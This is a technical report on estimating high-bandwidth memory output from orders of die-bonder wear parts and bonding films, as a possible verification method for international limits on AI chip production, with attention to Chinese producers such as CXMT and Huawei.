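# Estimating HBM Output from Orders of Die-Bonder Parts and Bonding Materials

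## How HBM stacks are bonded and why monitors would count them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as a vertical stack of chips that sits next to the processor it serves. Each chip, called a die, is cut from a finished silicon wafer. The base die, at the bottom, handles traffic with the processor, and the memory dies sit on top of it. An "8-high" stack has eight memory dies, and the newest products have twelve or sixteen. The memory dies are DRAM, the same basic technology as a laptop's main memory.

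AI processors need this arrangement because they can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, write for the equipment maker Applied Materials that data movement between processor and memory increasingly limits advanced AI chips. HBM eases this problem because the stack and processor share an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that joins them with a great many short wires. The research group Epoch AI points out that stacking also fits far more memory into the same area.

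Each processor design uses a fixed number of HBM stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell uses eight, so a country with one million suitable stacks can finish at most 125,000 Blackwell-type processors, however many logic chips it has. A limit on HBM would therefore also limit AI processors, and an international agreement on AI might include one. To check compliance, monitors might be able to estimate how many stacks a factory makes from its orders for the tips, heaters and films that its bonding machines use up.

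### From wafer to working stack

Before stacking the dies, the memory maker plates through-silicon vias and microbumps onto the DRAM wafer. Through-silicon vias are metal-filled holes that run vertically through each die, and microbumps are tiny solder contacts that join one die to the next.

Manufacturers then thin the wafer by grinding away most of it from the back, because the finished stack has a height limit. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports a talk by Jaesik Lee, a packaging engineer at SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, who said that an HBM stack can be no taller than 775 microns. That is the thickness of a standard logic wafer, and a taller stack would stick up above the processor beside it when the cooling plate goes on. Adding layers therefore requires thinner dies and narrower gaps. In SK hynix's 16-high product, which customers were testing in August 2026, the memory dies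 are about 50 microns thick and the gaps between them are half the size of those in the 12-high version.

A saw or laser next cuts the thinned wafer into dies while an adhesive tape holds it together. A vacuum tip called a collet lifts each good die off the tape. The die then goes to a die bonder, usually a thermocompression (TC) bonder, which places dies with heat and pressure. The machine's moving bond head holds the die by vacuum on a hard tip called the nozzle, and a fast ceramic heater behind the nozzle heats the die. Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the bonder maker ASMPT, gives the supplier's own figures of placement to within 2 microns, with under 0.8 as the next target, and nozzle temperatures of up to 400 °C.

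A bond cycle is the placing and pressing of one die, so an 8-high stack takes eight cycles and a 16-high stack takes sixteen. A filler must also close the gaps between dies to protect the joints and carry heat away. Makers test the dies before stacking and the stacks at the end. One cracked die or bad joint can still ruin a whole stack, so the number of working stacks is always lower than the number started. For a new producer it can be much lower, as the yields reported for China's first HBM3E suggest.

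### Three bonding processes and their users

The order of soldering and filling depends on the process. In thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), the factory laminates an adhesive film onto the wafer before cutting it, so every die carries its own filler. The bonder then heats and presses the die, forming the solder joints while the film fills the gap around them. Eitan says the process controls warping and gap height well and can handle bumps less than 20 microns apart. But it is slow and expensive, and the polymer film conducts heat poorly. TC-NCF would suit a monitor best, because each die gets a full cycle of heat and pressure and carries a piece of film of known size.

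MR-MUF (mass reflow with molded underfill) does most of the soldering outside the bonder. The bonder places all the dies, an oven melts all the bumps together, and a molding step fills the gaps with resin. The process is faster, and the resin conducts heat better than film does. But heating a whole stack at once makes warping and gap height hard to control. Lee called controlling them and filling the halved gaps the main manufacturing challenge of 16-high stacks. The bonder still handles every die but presumably puts less strain on its nozzles and heaters, so a part life taken from a TC-NCF line may be wrong for an MR-MUF line.

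Some processes already combine features of the two methods. ASMPT offers one in which a plasma strips oxide from the metal, the bonder joins each die by heat and pressure without flux or film, and molded underfill follows. The company reports making a 16-high sample with a major HBM supplier. A factory that adopted this process would still wear out bond-head parts but would stop ordering film and flux.

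Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without solder or film, and needs extremely flat surfaces. Its adoption in HBM has been expected for some time. Samsung publicly committed to it for HBM4 in May 2025. The standards body JEDEC then raised the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 microns, which removed the immediate need. In July 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) cited industry sources who thought the near-term case had weakened for both Samsung and SK hynix. Lee said in August that SK hynix did not expect to use the technique before HBM5, two steps beyond the HBM4 now in production. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, doubts even that date because of process control and cost. SK hynix will adopt hybrid bonding only once yield and product lifetime are good enough, according to 헤럴드경제's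 *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). Industry sources cited by Tom's Hardware say the company's first production order for hybrid bonders was for a single system worth about $15 million. The industry is also discussing raising the height limit again, to between 825 and 900 microns, which would further delay the change.

So in late 2026, HBM in volume production is soldered, and Eitan confirms that makers use both TC-NCF and MR-MUF at high volume. SK hynix uses MR-MUF. The industry generally believes that Samsung and Micron, the other two large producers, use TC-NCF, but a monitor should treat that as an assumption until it has seen their production lines. The process at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is even less clear.

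### Capacity, throughput and the chain of inference

Inspectors can count bonders to estimate how many stacks a state could make, but not how many it does make. Suppose an agreement lets a state make two million 8-high stacks a year, and inspectors find ten bonders. If each can complete 500 bond cycles an hour and is available for 7,000 hours a year (figures chosen only for illustration), the ten could complete 35 million cycles a year, enough for about 4.4 million stacks. Ignoring rejects, the state would make 1.75 million stacks if it ran the bonders at 40% of that capacity, which the agreement allows, but 3.5 million at 80%, which would break it.

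Counting the bonders measures capacity, but the agreement in the example limits throughput, the amount they actually produce. Permanent cameras or resident inspectors could measure throughput, if the state allows them. Purchases of wear parts offer another way to estimate it, because nozzles wear out with use and an idle machine needs few new ones. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how long a nozzle lasts and how many spares the factory holds.

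To estimate HBM output from part orders, the monitor first adds the stock held at the start of the period and subtracts the stock left at the end, which gives the number of parts used. Multiplying by part life, the number of bond cycles a part lasts, gives total bond cycles. Dividing by the number of memory dies per stack gives the stacks started, and multiplying by the stacking yield gives working stacks. With bonding materials, the monitor doesn't need to know part life, because a given area of film covers a given number of dies.

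Every step of the estimate requires a number that the monitor may not have, and the errors multiply. Stack height alone can change the result by a factor of two, since the same number of bond cycles makes half as many 16-high stacks as 8-high ones. The bonders may also be used for other products. ASMPT markets its machine for processors as well as memory, so a factory could wear out many nozzles without making any HBM.

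### What the verification proposals cover

No international agreement limiting HBM or AI chip production is in force, but there are proposals for how states might verify one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for following AI chips through their supply chain rather than trying to find secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, whereas distributed training may let many small sites work as one large one. A monitor would establish where the chips are at a starting date, either by declaration and inspection or by watching the factories, and then track them. The paper lists tracking the chip supply chain among the measures on which work must begin early.

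*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, three include inspections of chip factories, two propose caps on chip production, and two propose export controls on chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible because so few firms matter. They name HBM as one of the bottlenecks, since only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Under the regime they consider sufficient, a factory must stop production if monitors cannot track it.

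None of their categories covers spare parts or bonding materials, and the comparison does not mention using parts orders to estimate output. This doesn't quite prove that all eight proposals ignore them, because the comparison merges related policies, of which one proposal alone lists up to a hundred. A passing mention could fall under equipment controls or under financial intelligence, which two proposals include. The omission is understandable, because with three known producers in countries that might cooperate, a monitor could ask for production records and check them on site. Parts orders become more useful when a producer is new or unwilling to share its records.

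### China in 2026

China is now close to that situation. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, on 1 September, called this risk production, a trial stage before full manufacturing, and named Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head among the firms testing it. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a source who expected limited production within two months.

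Accounts differ on whether CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM by the end of November. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Less than two weeks later, 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, relayed a Morgan Stanley report that CXMT had begun mass production in November. Both may be right if the first volumes are small. 장 also puts the opening of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai at the end of the year instead of the middle, so any stacking in November was probably done elsewhere. A contractor may have done it. The South China Morning Post, citing Reuters, reported in 2024 that CXMT had developed sample HBM with the packaging firm Tongfu Microelectronics. A monitor who looked only at CXMT's own purchases could miss bonders bought by a contractor.

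Outside estimates of Chinese output currently start from capacity. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI takes this forecast and adjusts for yield and for a five-month delay between wafer and finished processor. This method is reasonable given the available data, but it assumes that the wafer capacity is in use.

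Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the harder case. It describes the memory in its Ascend 950 processors as its own HBM, which TrendForce reports is called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Huawei had not disclosed how the memory is made or packaged when Tom's Hardware covered the announcement, and in November Downing still described it as HBM without a named source. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean firms' current products, and Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* lists Huawei and CXMT among the presenters at a chip conference in February 2027. However, a circuit design does not show which company bonds the stacks.

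Some of this memory may not be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, which it expects to make up half of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, a count of HBM stacks based on parts orders could be far lower than Huawei's chip shipments would suggest, even if nobody is hiding anything.

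Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC (Wuhan Xinxin), supply enough HBM for about 240,000 units of the 950DT. XMC denied in 2024 that it was developing HBM with Huawei, but Epoch AI's model assigns all of XMC's HBM output to Huawei. The remaining supply is foreign. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory. Those stacks were bonded on machines outside China, so Chinese orders for nozzles or film will not reflect them.

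## Choosing wear parts to count: collets, nozzles and heaters

To estimate how many stacks a state bonds itself, a monitor must first choose a part to count. The ideal part would wear by the same amount with every die, sell in large numbers, fit only HBM lines and have a measured life. No part in a bonder meets all these conditions. Collets and nozzles touch every die, but their makers rarely publish how long they last. The ceramic heater's life has been measured, but in a test that differs from HBM bonding in several ways.

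Parts are also more useful to count when a factory uses many of them. Making one million 8-high stacks takes eight million bond cycles, ignoring rejects. That would use up 80 parts that each last 100,000 cycles, but only four that each last two million. A box of ten spares with the longer life would cover 2.5 million stacks, so even a monitor who knew that life exactly would learn little from a year's orders.

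### Collets and ejector needles

Ejector needles push each die up from below the tape while the collet lifts it. The die then moves to the bond head, sometimes via another holder. *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a product page from the Dutch bonder maker Besi, describes a machine in which an arm picks up the die, turns it over and presents it to the bond head.

Collets for delicate dies have soft tips. Nupon Corp's *Die Pick-Up Tools Philippines* lists nitrile rubber as standard and Viton, a more heat-resistant rubber, for temperatures up to 250 °C. The Japanese maker Orte, listed in IPROS's *Colette Product List and Ranking from 6 Manufacturers, Suppliers and Companies*, also sells tips of silicone rubber, resin, carbide and ceramic. Hard tips resist wear better but can damage the die. Orte says one customer's carbide collet cracked half of its sensor chips, and that the cracking stopped when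 the customer changed to rubber. Those chips were indium phosphide and gallium arsenide, which break more easily than silicon. But a memory die 50 microns thick is fragile too, so an HBM maker probably can't make its collets last longer just by buying harder ones.

A rubber tip fails when it wears or gets dirty. It can stop sealing, which lets the die shift or fall, or become sticky, so that the die stays on the collet. Factories try to change the tip before either happens. According to *Die bonder and bonding method* (2016), a US patent, they replace collets when the die size changes, and also replace them more often to avoid damaging or soiling the dies. The patented machine carries a stack of new collets and a bin for used ones, and swaps the collet without removing its holder.

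A newer US patent application, *Bonding Apparatus, Determination Apparatus, and Method of Manufacturing Article* (2025), describes a bonder that keeps a running record for each collet. The record can include the number of dies picked up and bonded, the total pressure applied and the time spent holding dies. When one or more of these totals passes a limit, the machine discards and replaces the collet. The limit depends on the collet's material and size, and the machine can revise it using a pressure sensor or data from other bonders. The application gives no example of a limit in cycles.

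Such a record would be more useful to a monitor than the orders, because inspectors who could read it would have the number of bond cycles directly. Even a single look at the limit would show them how many cycles the factory runs a part before replacing it. An operator can also change the limit. Raising it from 50,000 to 100,000 cycles (both figures assumed for illustration) would halve the orders without changing output.

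The closest thing to a published collet life comes from Orte, which reports that one customer handled about 100,000 chips without any sticking to the tip. Orte doesn't say how many collets the customer used or what condition they were in afterwards, so the true life could be higher or lower. The chips were also only 0.75 mm across, whereas an HBM die is about a centimetre across, and the recommended collets were carbide and resin, not rubber.

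Collet orders are hard to link to HBM because any factory that packages chips may buy collets. A keyword search of trade records would also pick up many irrelevant orders, since about half of the entries in the IPROS list are for collets that hold cutting tools in machine tools or electrodes in welding torches. Some bonders pass each die between two or more holders, so one bond cycle wears more than one collet.

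Ejector needles are a worse choice. These thin metal pins become blunt or bent and can then crack a die or fail to free it. Royce Instruments, which makes die-handling machines, lists faulty needles and a wrong needle height among the reasons a die stays on the tape. Besi sells camera inspection of the needles and the cap around them. Neither company says how many cycles a needle lasts. The number of needles under each die also varies. Some bonders for very thin dies use sliding plates to peel the tape away, so a factory might make HBM without buying needles.

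### Nozzles

The nozzle has to grip the die, keep it flat and carry heat quickly between the heater and the die, according to *Better Thermal Management Improves Semiconductor Packaging* (2023), an article from Coherent, a nozzle maker. While the solder melts, the bond head moves the die down, then slightly up, then down again, so the nozzle has to keep its grip as the force changes.

Few materials are stiff, smooth and thermally conductive enough for nozzles. Coherent makes nozzles from two forms of silicon carbide and from diamond. Reaction-bonded silicon carbide is the cheapest. Single-crystal silicon carbide costs more and has a smoother surface. Diamond costs the most but conducts heat almost nine times as well as reaction-bonded silicon carbide. Coherent calls nozzles a consumable that users replace periodically, but it doesn't say how often.

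Silicon carbide and diamond are much harder than silicon, so abrasion probably takes a long time to ruin a nozzle. Residue is a more likely cause of failure, because adhesive that squeezes out from under the die can harden on the nozzle's face or block its vacuum holes. Besi specifies a tool flatness of plus or minus 1 micron, and a speck of adhesive a few microns thick would exceed that and press unevenly on the die. *Semiconductor bonding tool*, an older US patent, lists build-up of material among the problems with bonding tools, alongside abrasion and loss of the tip's shape.

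If residue is what usually ends a nozzle's service, nozzle orders will depend partly on how well the factory cleans and on when it chooses to replace nozzles. A new nozzle or collet has to press evenly. Sensor Products' *Adjustment of chip suction jig (die collet) for use in die bonding* recommends testing it on a dummy wafer with a film that changes color under pressure, and warns that without such a check, correcting an uneven fit by trial and error can take up to a day. An HBM maker has to weigh that lost time against the risk of spoiling a stack that already contains eleven good dies. A producer with plenty of nozzles would probably change them early, while one that struggles to import them might keep using them until they fail.

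Wire bonding, which connects a chip to its package with fine wires, has better figures for tool life. TOTO's *Bonding Capillaries* reports supplier tests in which the ceramic tip that guides the wire lasted for 2.5 million to 3 million bonds. Wire bonders can also count the tip's contacts, and the machine in *Wire bonding method and apparatus* signals a tool change after a set number. But the tip touches a tiny area and doesn't heat and cool with each bond, so its life doesn't indicate how long an HBM nozzle will last.

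Nozzles are useful to count because their outline and vacuum holes must suit the die, so a drawing or part number can link an order to a particular product. This is rarely possible with rubber tips. The same fit creates a false signal when products change, because a factory that moves to a larger die needs a full set of new nozzles, however little the old ones have worn. *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동* (권, 2026) reports from a Seoul trade show that Hanmi, a leading Korean bonder maker, will launch a "wide" bonder in 2027 for the larger dies of future HBM.

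### Ceramic heaters

A heater wears out mainly through changes of temperature. For each die, the bond head must heat past the melting point of solder and then cool enough to pick up the next one. *High productivity thermo compression flip chip bonding* puts this cycle at 7 to 15 seconds on the machines then on the market. Besi's figure of up to 1,000 dies an hour with two bond heads is consistent with this, since each head would bond one die every 7.2 seconds at that maximum rate. On a line that works this way, every bond cycle is also one heating cycle, which gives a monitor the close link it needs between heater wear and the number of dies bonded.

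The heater is usually made of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well and expands little. Lin's *Advanced Ceramic Heaters*, written for the heater maker Watlow, reports a model in which alumina, a cheaper ceramic, had about three times as much stress. Uneven heating causes this stress because the hotter parts of the plate expand more than the cooler parts, and if this happens often enough, the ceramic cracks.

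Watlow built a series of aluminium nitride heaters, 55 mm long and 1.5 mm thick, and cycled them between 100 and 700 °C at full power. Lin estimated from the failures that the heaters last about 460,000 cycles on average. At that rate, a million 8-high stacks would use up about 17 heaters, and a bond head working at 500 cycles an hour would need a new heater about every 920 hours, or a little over five weeks of continuous running.

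This is the only lifetime figure for a die-bonder heater that comes with a description of the test, but it is old. Tech Briefs carried the same result in January 2007, before HBM existed. Conditions in a modern bonder also differ from those in the test, and some of the differences should lengthen heater life while others should shorten it. The temperature swing is smaller, since Besi's tool reaches at most 420 °C, and that should lengthen life. But Besi's tool heats at 200 °C per second, compared with about 150 for Lin's heaters, and faster heating makes the temperature across the plate less even. A bonder also presses on its heater, and Lin mentions no pressing in the test. The figure of 460,000 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for HBM.

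Makers are still trying to speed up the cycle. *Analysis of Cooling Performance of Hybrid Heat Sink According to Channel Geometries* (고, 김 and colleagues, 2025) compared cooling-channel shapes in a computer simulation of heaters for HBM bonding. Only a zigzag channel angled at 30 degrees cooled the heater to 100 °C within 10 seconds, an improvement of 8.9% on the reference design. The study did not calculate the effect on heater life, but faster cooling could add to the stress in the ceramic, as faster heating does.

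Some heaters will fail while their ceramic is still intact. Cerameric's *SEMIXICON Aluminum Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater* has a built-in temperature sensor, so if the sensor fails, the whole heater may need replacing. Cerameric advertises durability under repeated heating but doesn't say how many cycles the heater lasts. Besi advertises improved electrical contacts for its heated tools, which suggests the contacts had been a weak point.

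### Tool holders and the 67-fold difference

The tool holder, which fixes the heated tool to the rest of the bond head, is the clearest published example of how much part life can vary. In slides from 2016, Hugo Pristauz of Besi reported that one holder design cracked after 30,000 cycles, while another lasted more than two million, at least 67 times as long.

Thermal expansion can explain it. The heater swells as its temperature rises, while the holder stays cooler and swells less. If the holder grips the heater rigidly, each pushes against the other. For a part that cannot expand at all in one direction, the stress is

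σ = E × α × ΔT

where E is the material's stiffness, α is its expansion per degree and ΔT is the rise in temperature. Lin gives a stiffness of 330 gigapascals for aluminium nitride and an expansion of 4.5 millionths per degree. A rise of 300 °C then produces about 446 megapascals, which is more than the average strength of 371 megapascals that Lin reports for the ceramic. Real mounts give way a little, and ceramics withstand squeezing far better than pulling, so the part need not break the first time it heats up. But a rigid design leaves little margin.

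If the holder is ceramic, a modest cut in stress can greatly extend its life. Small cracks in a ceramic grow with each loading cycle, and the number of cycles to failure falls steeply as stress rises, roughly as 1/σⁿ. The exponent n for ceramics is often 10 or more. If it is 20 (an assumption for illustration), a 67-fold gain in life requires only 19% less stress, because 1.234²⁰ is about 67. If it is 10, the stress must fall by 34%. A more flexible mount, or a holder that expands at nearly the same rate as the heater, could plausibly achieve either reduction. A metal holder would probably need a larger cut in stress.

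The same arithmetic makes it risky to use a heater life from another machine. With an exponent of 20, a 10% difference in stress changes life by a factor of almost seven. Halving the stress would multiply life about a million times, but the formula is of little use at that point because a contact or sensor would fail long before the ceramic did.

Suppose a monitor finds that a factory used up 40 holders in a year. They would account for 150,000 8-high stacks if each holder lasted 30,000 cycles, or 10 million stacks if each lasted two million. That range is too wide to support a limit on HBM, so the monitor would have to know which design the factory uses.

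Pristauz's figures are ten years old and describe one company's designs, so they should not be used as the part life of any current bonder. Besi's product page advertises a new holder that resists thermal stress, perhaps a result of the same work, but doesn't give its life. The page may be no newer than the slides, since it names thermocompression with capillary underfill (a liquid resin that seeps between the dies) as the established process for stacked memory, which is no longer true of HBM.

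Orders for the rest of the bond head are a poor measure of output. Coherent describes a head with motors on air bearings, a stage that tilts the die, a cooler and an array of sensors. Air bearings hardly wear because their surfaces do not touch, and a factory mostly buys a complete head for a repair or as part of a new machine. An order for heads is therefore better evidence of capacity than of throughput. The number of heads per machine also varies. Besi's bonder has two, and DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's page, lists Hanmi models with four.

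### How the process changes wear

The same nozzle can last much longer on one line than on another, because wear depends on the bonder's settings as well as the number of dies. On Besi's bonder, the operator can set the force anywhere from 3 to 250 newtons, and also chooses the peak temperature, the heating rate and how far the head cools between dies. In the bonding of thick copper wire to power chips, where tools wear out quickly, Broekelmann, Hunstig and colleagues (2016) made tools last more than 15 times as long through several changes, including better process settings and a special tool material. A similar improvement on an HBM line would cut nozzle orders by more than 90% at the same output.

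In TC-NCF, the film adds to the wear. Heat softens it, and pressure squeezes some of it out around the edges of the die. When the die is only 50 microns thick, the film doesn't have to rise far to reach the nozzle. Thinner dies should therefore dirty the nozzle more. Because 16-high stacks use thinner dies than 8-high stacks, a nozzle life measured on 8-high stacks may be too long for 16-high ones.

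Two of the Hanmi models that DKSH lists offer "film assist bonding". The page doesn't explain the term, but it normally refers to a thin release film that runs between the nozzle and the die and catches the adhesive. On a machine like this, the film keeps the nozzle cleaner, so nozzle orders fall. If the film advances by a fixed length for each die, it would be better to count film than nozzles.

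The two four-head Hanmi models list "low force bonding" instead, which would suit MR-MUF. If the bond head only places the die and the soldering happens in the oven, the heater's temperature may swing much less, or hardly at all. A factory could then make millions of stacks while buying almost no heaters. Collets would wear as before, since every die still has to be picked off the tape. Nozzles would be under less force and wouldn't be exposed to squeezed-out film, but flux could still foul them. Besi lists preventing yield loss and downtime from flux among its machine's features.

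A process can also bond several dies in one full heating cycle. 권 reports that the HBM bonder from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, handles up to 6,000 units an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds. A machine that took 7 seconds to heat and cool for each die would need about 12 heads to reach that rate. 권 doesn't explain the figure, but the machine may use collective bonding, fixing each die briefly and then finishing several in a single longer press. If eight dies shared one full heating cycle, the heaters would run an eighth as many cycles per stack, and a monitor who assumed one cycle per die would estimate an eighth of the true output.

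### Cleaning and refurbishment

A part that is cleaned or repaired and then reused does more bond cycles without a new order. Orte offers to reuse the metal shank of a resin collet and replace only the tip, and this replacement may appear in the accounts as a service rather than a purchase. The supplier in IPROS's *Resin collet (replaceable)* exhibits ultrasonic cleaning machines together with its collets and ejector needles, though it doesn't say which parts the machines clean. Cleaning can't restore worn rubber, but it can remove adhesive from the face of a silicon carbide nozzle, and a workshop with the right equipment could probably also polish the face flat again several times.

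Refurbishment always lowers a monitor's estimate of output if the monitor doesn't know about it. If a nozzle lasts L cycles when new, and the factory refurbishes it k times, each time restoring a fraction r of its original life, it lasts L × (1 + k × r) cycles in total. With three refurbishments that each restore 80% (again an assumption), the nozzle lasts 3.4 times as many cycles as one discarded when it first wears out. A monitor who assumed no refurbishment would estimate less than a third of the true output. This makes refurbishment attractive to a state that wants to hide production, but it is also normal practice for a state that finds nozzles expensive or hard to import.

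A bonder's design determines what a factory has to buy when something fails. The patent class listing *H01L2224/75266* includes a 2025 application for a bonder whose pressing tool comes off its heater, so the factory can replace either one alone. Besi's bond tools have the heater, cooler and temperature sensor built in, so a factory might have to replace or repair the whole unit because of one faulty sensor. A monitor therefore has to find out what each supplier includes under one part number before comparing orders from two factories.

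Discarded parts would help settle some of these questions. A monitor who examined used nozzles could see whether they had cracked, clogged or worn, and whether anyone had polished them. If the nozzles also carried serial numbers that matched the machine's records, the monitor could measure part life on that line instead of relying on suppliers' figures.

### Which parts to count first

The nozzle is the best part to count first because it is more specific to HBM than the other parts. Its life is unknown, but inspectors can measure it on site. On a TC-NCF line, the heater comes next because it goes through a heating cycle with each die and its life has been measured at least once. On an MR-MUF line, the collet is a better second choice. Counting two parts is safer than counting one, since a new cleaning method might cut nozzle orders but would leave heater orders unchanged.

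The ranking below is for a TC-NCF line that bonds each die separately. The quantities are for one million 8-high stacks, ignoring rejects and refurbishment.

| Rank and part | How closely use follows bond cycles | Number used | How specific to HBM | How well its life is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nozzle | Closely, but cleaning and release film weaken the link | 8 to 80, assuming lives of 1 million to 100,000 cycles | High if the order gives the die size | Poorly: Coherent calls it a consumable but gives no life |
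| 2. Ceramic heater | Closely if each die gets a full heating cycle | About 17, from the life measured by Lin | Moderate: other thermocompression bonding uses similar heaters | One test, published by 2007, under different conditions |
| 3. Collet | Closely, but factories often change it early | 40 to 400, assuming lives of 200,000 to 20,000 cycles | Low: most chip packaging uses collets | Poorly: one supplier case of about 100,000 chips, not a life |
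| 4. Tool holder | Depends on the design | From about 267 to fewer than 4, from Pristauz's figures | Moderate: specific to a bonder model | Two supplier figures from 2016, at least 67 times apart |
| 5. Ejector needles | Loosely: the number per die varies, and some machines use none | Unknown | Low | No published figure |
| 6. Complete bond head | Hardly at all: mostly repairs and new machines | Few | Moderate: specific to a bonder model | No published figure |

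## Counting bonding films, flux and underfill

The main weakness of nozzles, heaters and collets as evidence is that nobody outside the factory knows how long they last. Bonding materials largely avoid this problem because die size and stack design determine how much each die needs. An operator can clean a nozzle and run it for longer, but can't use the same piece of film twice. Factories also buy materials in larger quantities. A million 8-high stacks might use up 17 heaters, but they need more than four kilometres of film, so even modest changes in output should show up in the orders.

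Which material to count depends on the bonding process. A TC-NCF line buys film, while an MR-MUF line buys flux and molding compound. A monitor who counts the wrong material could see no orders from a factory running at full capacity.

### How the film is used

Memory makers adopted film partly because paste, the older alternative, was messy on thin dies. On dies less than 50 microns thick, paste can get onto the top of the die and the bonding tool, according to Guino and Bai in *3D Packaging Technologies Benefit from Proven Underfill Protection*, a paper from the German adhesive maker Henkel.

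The factory trims the film at the wafer's edge and later cuts film and silicon together, so each die has a piece of film exactly its own size. During bonding, the bumps push through the softened film, which then hardens around the joints. With Henkel's product, this takes three seconds.

The factory has little freedom to use less film. Film that is too thin leaves gaps around the joints, while any excess squeezes out at the edges. Bailey, in *Resonac to expand production capacity for semiconductor materials*, writes that the thickness must be accurate to within a micron. Henkel sells film from 12 to 52 microns thick and tailors it to each application, so the thickness on an order is also a clue to the product. A 16-high stack must fit under the same height limit as a 12-high one, so it needs thinner film.

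### Film needed per stack

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 0.0707 m². Film comes on a roll, and cutting a circle from a strip as wide as the wafer takes 27% more film than the wafer's area. If the factory also leaves a 10 mm margin on every side (an assumption for illustration), each wafer uses a 320 by 320 mm square, or 0.1024 m². If a supplier delivered the film already cut into circles, the factory's orders would not include this extra film, so the monitor has to check which form the factory buys.

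The number of dies on the wafer depends on their size. ServeTheHome, reporting on slides from SK hynix, gives a package size of 10 × 11 mm, growing to 12.4 × 11 mm for HBM4. The bare die is slightly smaller than the package, but the saw also needs some space between dies, so the package size is a fair stand-in. A common estimate of the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

D ≈ πr² / A − 2πr / √(2A)

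where r is the wafer's radius and A is the area of one die. The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. With r = 150 mm and A = 110 mm², the formula gives 643 − 64, or about 580 dies. For the larger HBM4 size it gives about 460. A monitor who used the older size for an HBM4 line would overestimate its output by about 26%.

Each memory die carries one layer of film and the base die needs none, so an 8-high stack has eight layers. Monitors can check the number of layers by taking a product apart. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a teardown of a Micron HBM3E stack, which had 12 memory dies on its base die.

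If every die and stack worked, a million 8-high stacks would need eight million dies, or about 13,800 wafers, and 1,400 m² of film. In practice many dies fail. For CXMT's 8-high HBM3, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of the dies on a wafer are good and that 70% of the stacks made from them work. These figures come from a model by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, not from measurements. At those rates, only about a quarter of the dies end up in a working stack, so the factory needs about four times as much film.

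| Stack | Wafers for 1 million stacks, no losses | Film, no losses | Film with the yields assumed by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high | 13,800 | 1,400 m² | 5,800 m² |
| 12-high | 20,700 | 2,100 m² | 8,600 m² |
| 16-high | 27,600 | 2,800 m² | 11,500 m² |

The last column is probably too low for the taller stacks, because Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's yield to fall as it adds layers. In general, the film used is

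F = N × H × a / (D × y₁ × y₂)

where N is the number of working stacks, H is the number of memory dies in each, a is the film used per wafer, y₁ is the share of dies on the wafer that are good and y₂ is the stacking yield. A monitor can measure a by watching the factory laminate a few wafers, and can get H and D from a sample of the product. The yields are harder to find out, and they matter most. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays Reuters' figures of 20% to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E and around 70% for SK hynix. A film order that would make a million stacks at 70% would make only about 350,000 at 24.5%, the overall yield that Wang and colleagues' figures imply.

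Some film never ends up in a stack. Factories laminate test wafers, and a badly laminated wafer may need a second piece of film. But a factory that tested its wafers before laminating them could throw out the worst, which would cut its film use without reducing output much. Film use per wafer should therefore be steady on a mature line but may be erratic on a new one.

These large areas of film contain very little adhesive. Across Henkel's range of thicknesses, the film for a million 8-high stacks contains 17 to 73 litres, assuming no losses. The backing and the roll may make up most of a shipment's weight.

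### Comparing film with nozzles to estimate yield

The factory laminates film onto the whole wafer, including the dies that have failed their tests. The collet and nozzle then handle only the dies that go into a stack, and the bad ones stay on the tape with their film. A monitor who knows both totals can divide the number of dies bonded by the number laminated to get the share that were good enough to stack.

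Suppose a factory uses 1,024 m² of film in a quarter. At 0.1024 m² per wafer, that is enough for 10,000 wafers, or 5.8 million dies. If nozzle use implies about two million bond cycles in the same quarter, about 35% of the dies were good. The factory started about 250,000 8-high stacks, but this comparison can't show how many worked, because a stack that fails its final test uses as many bond cycles as one that passes.

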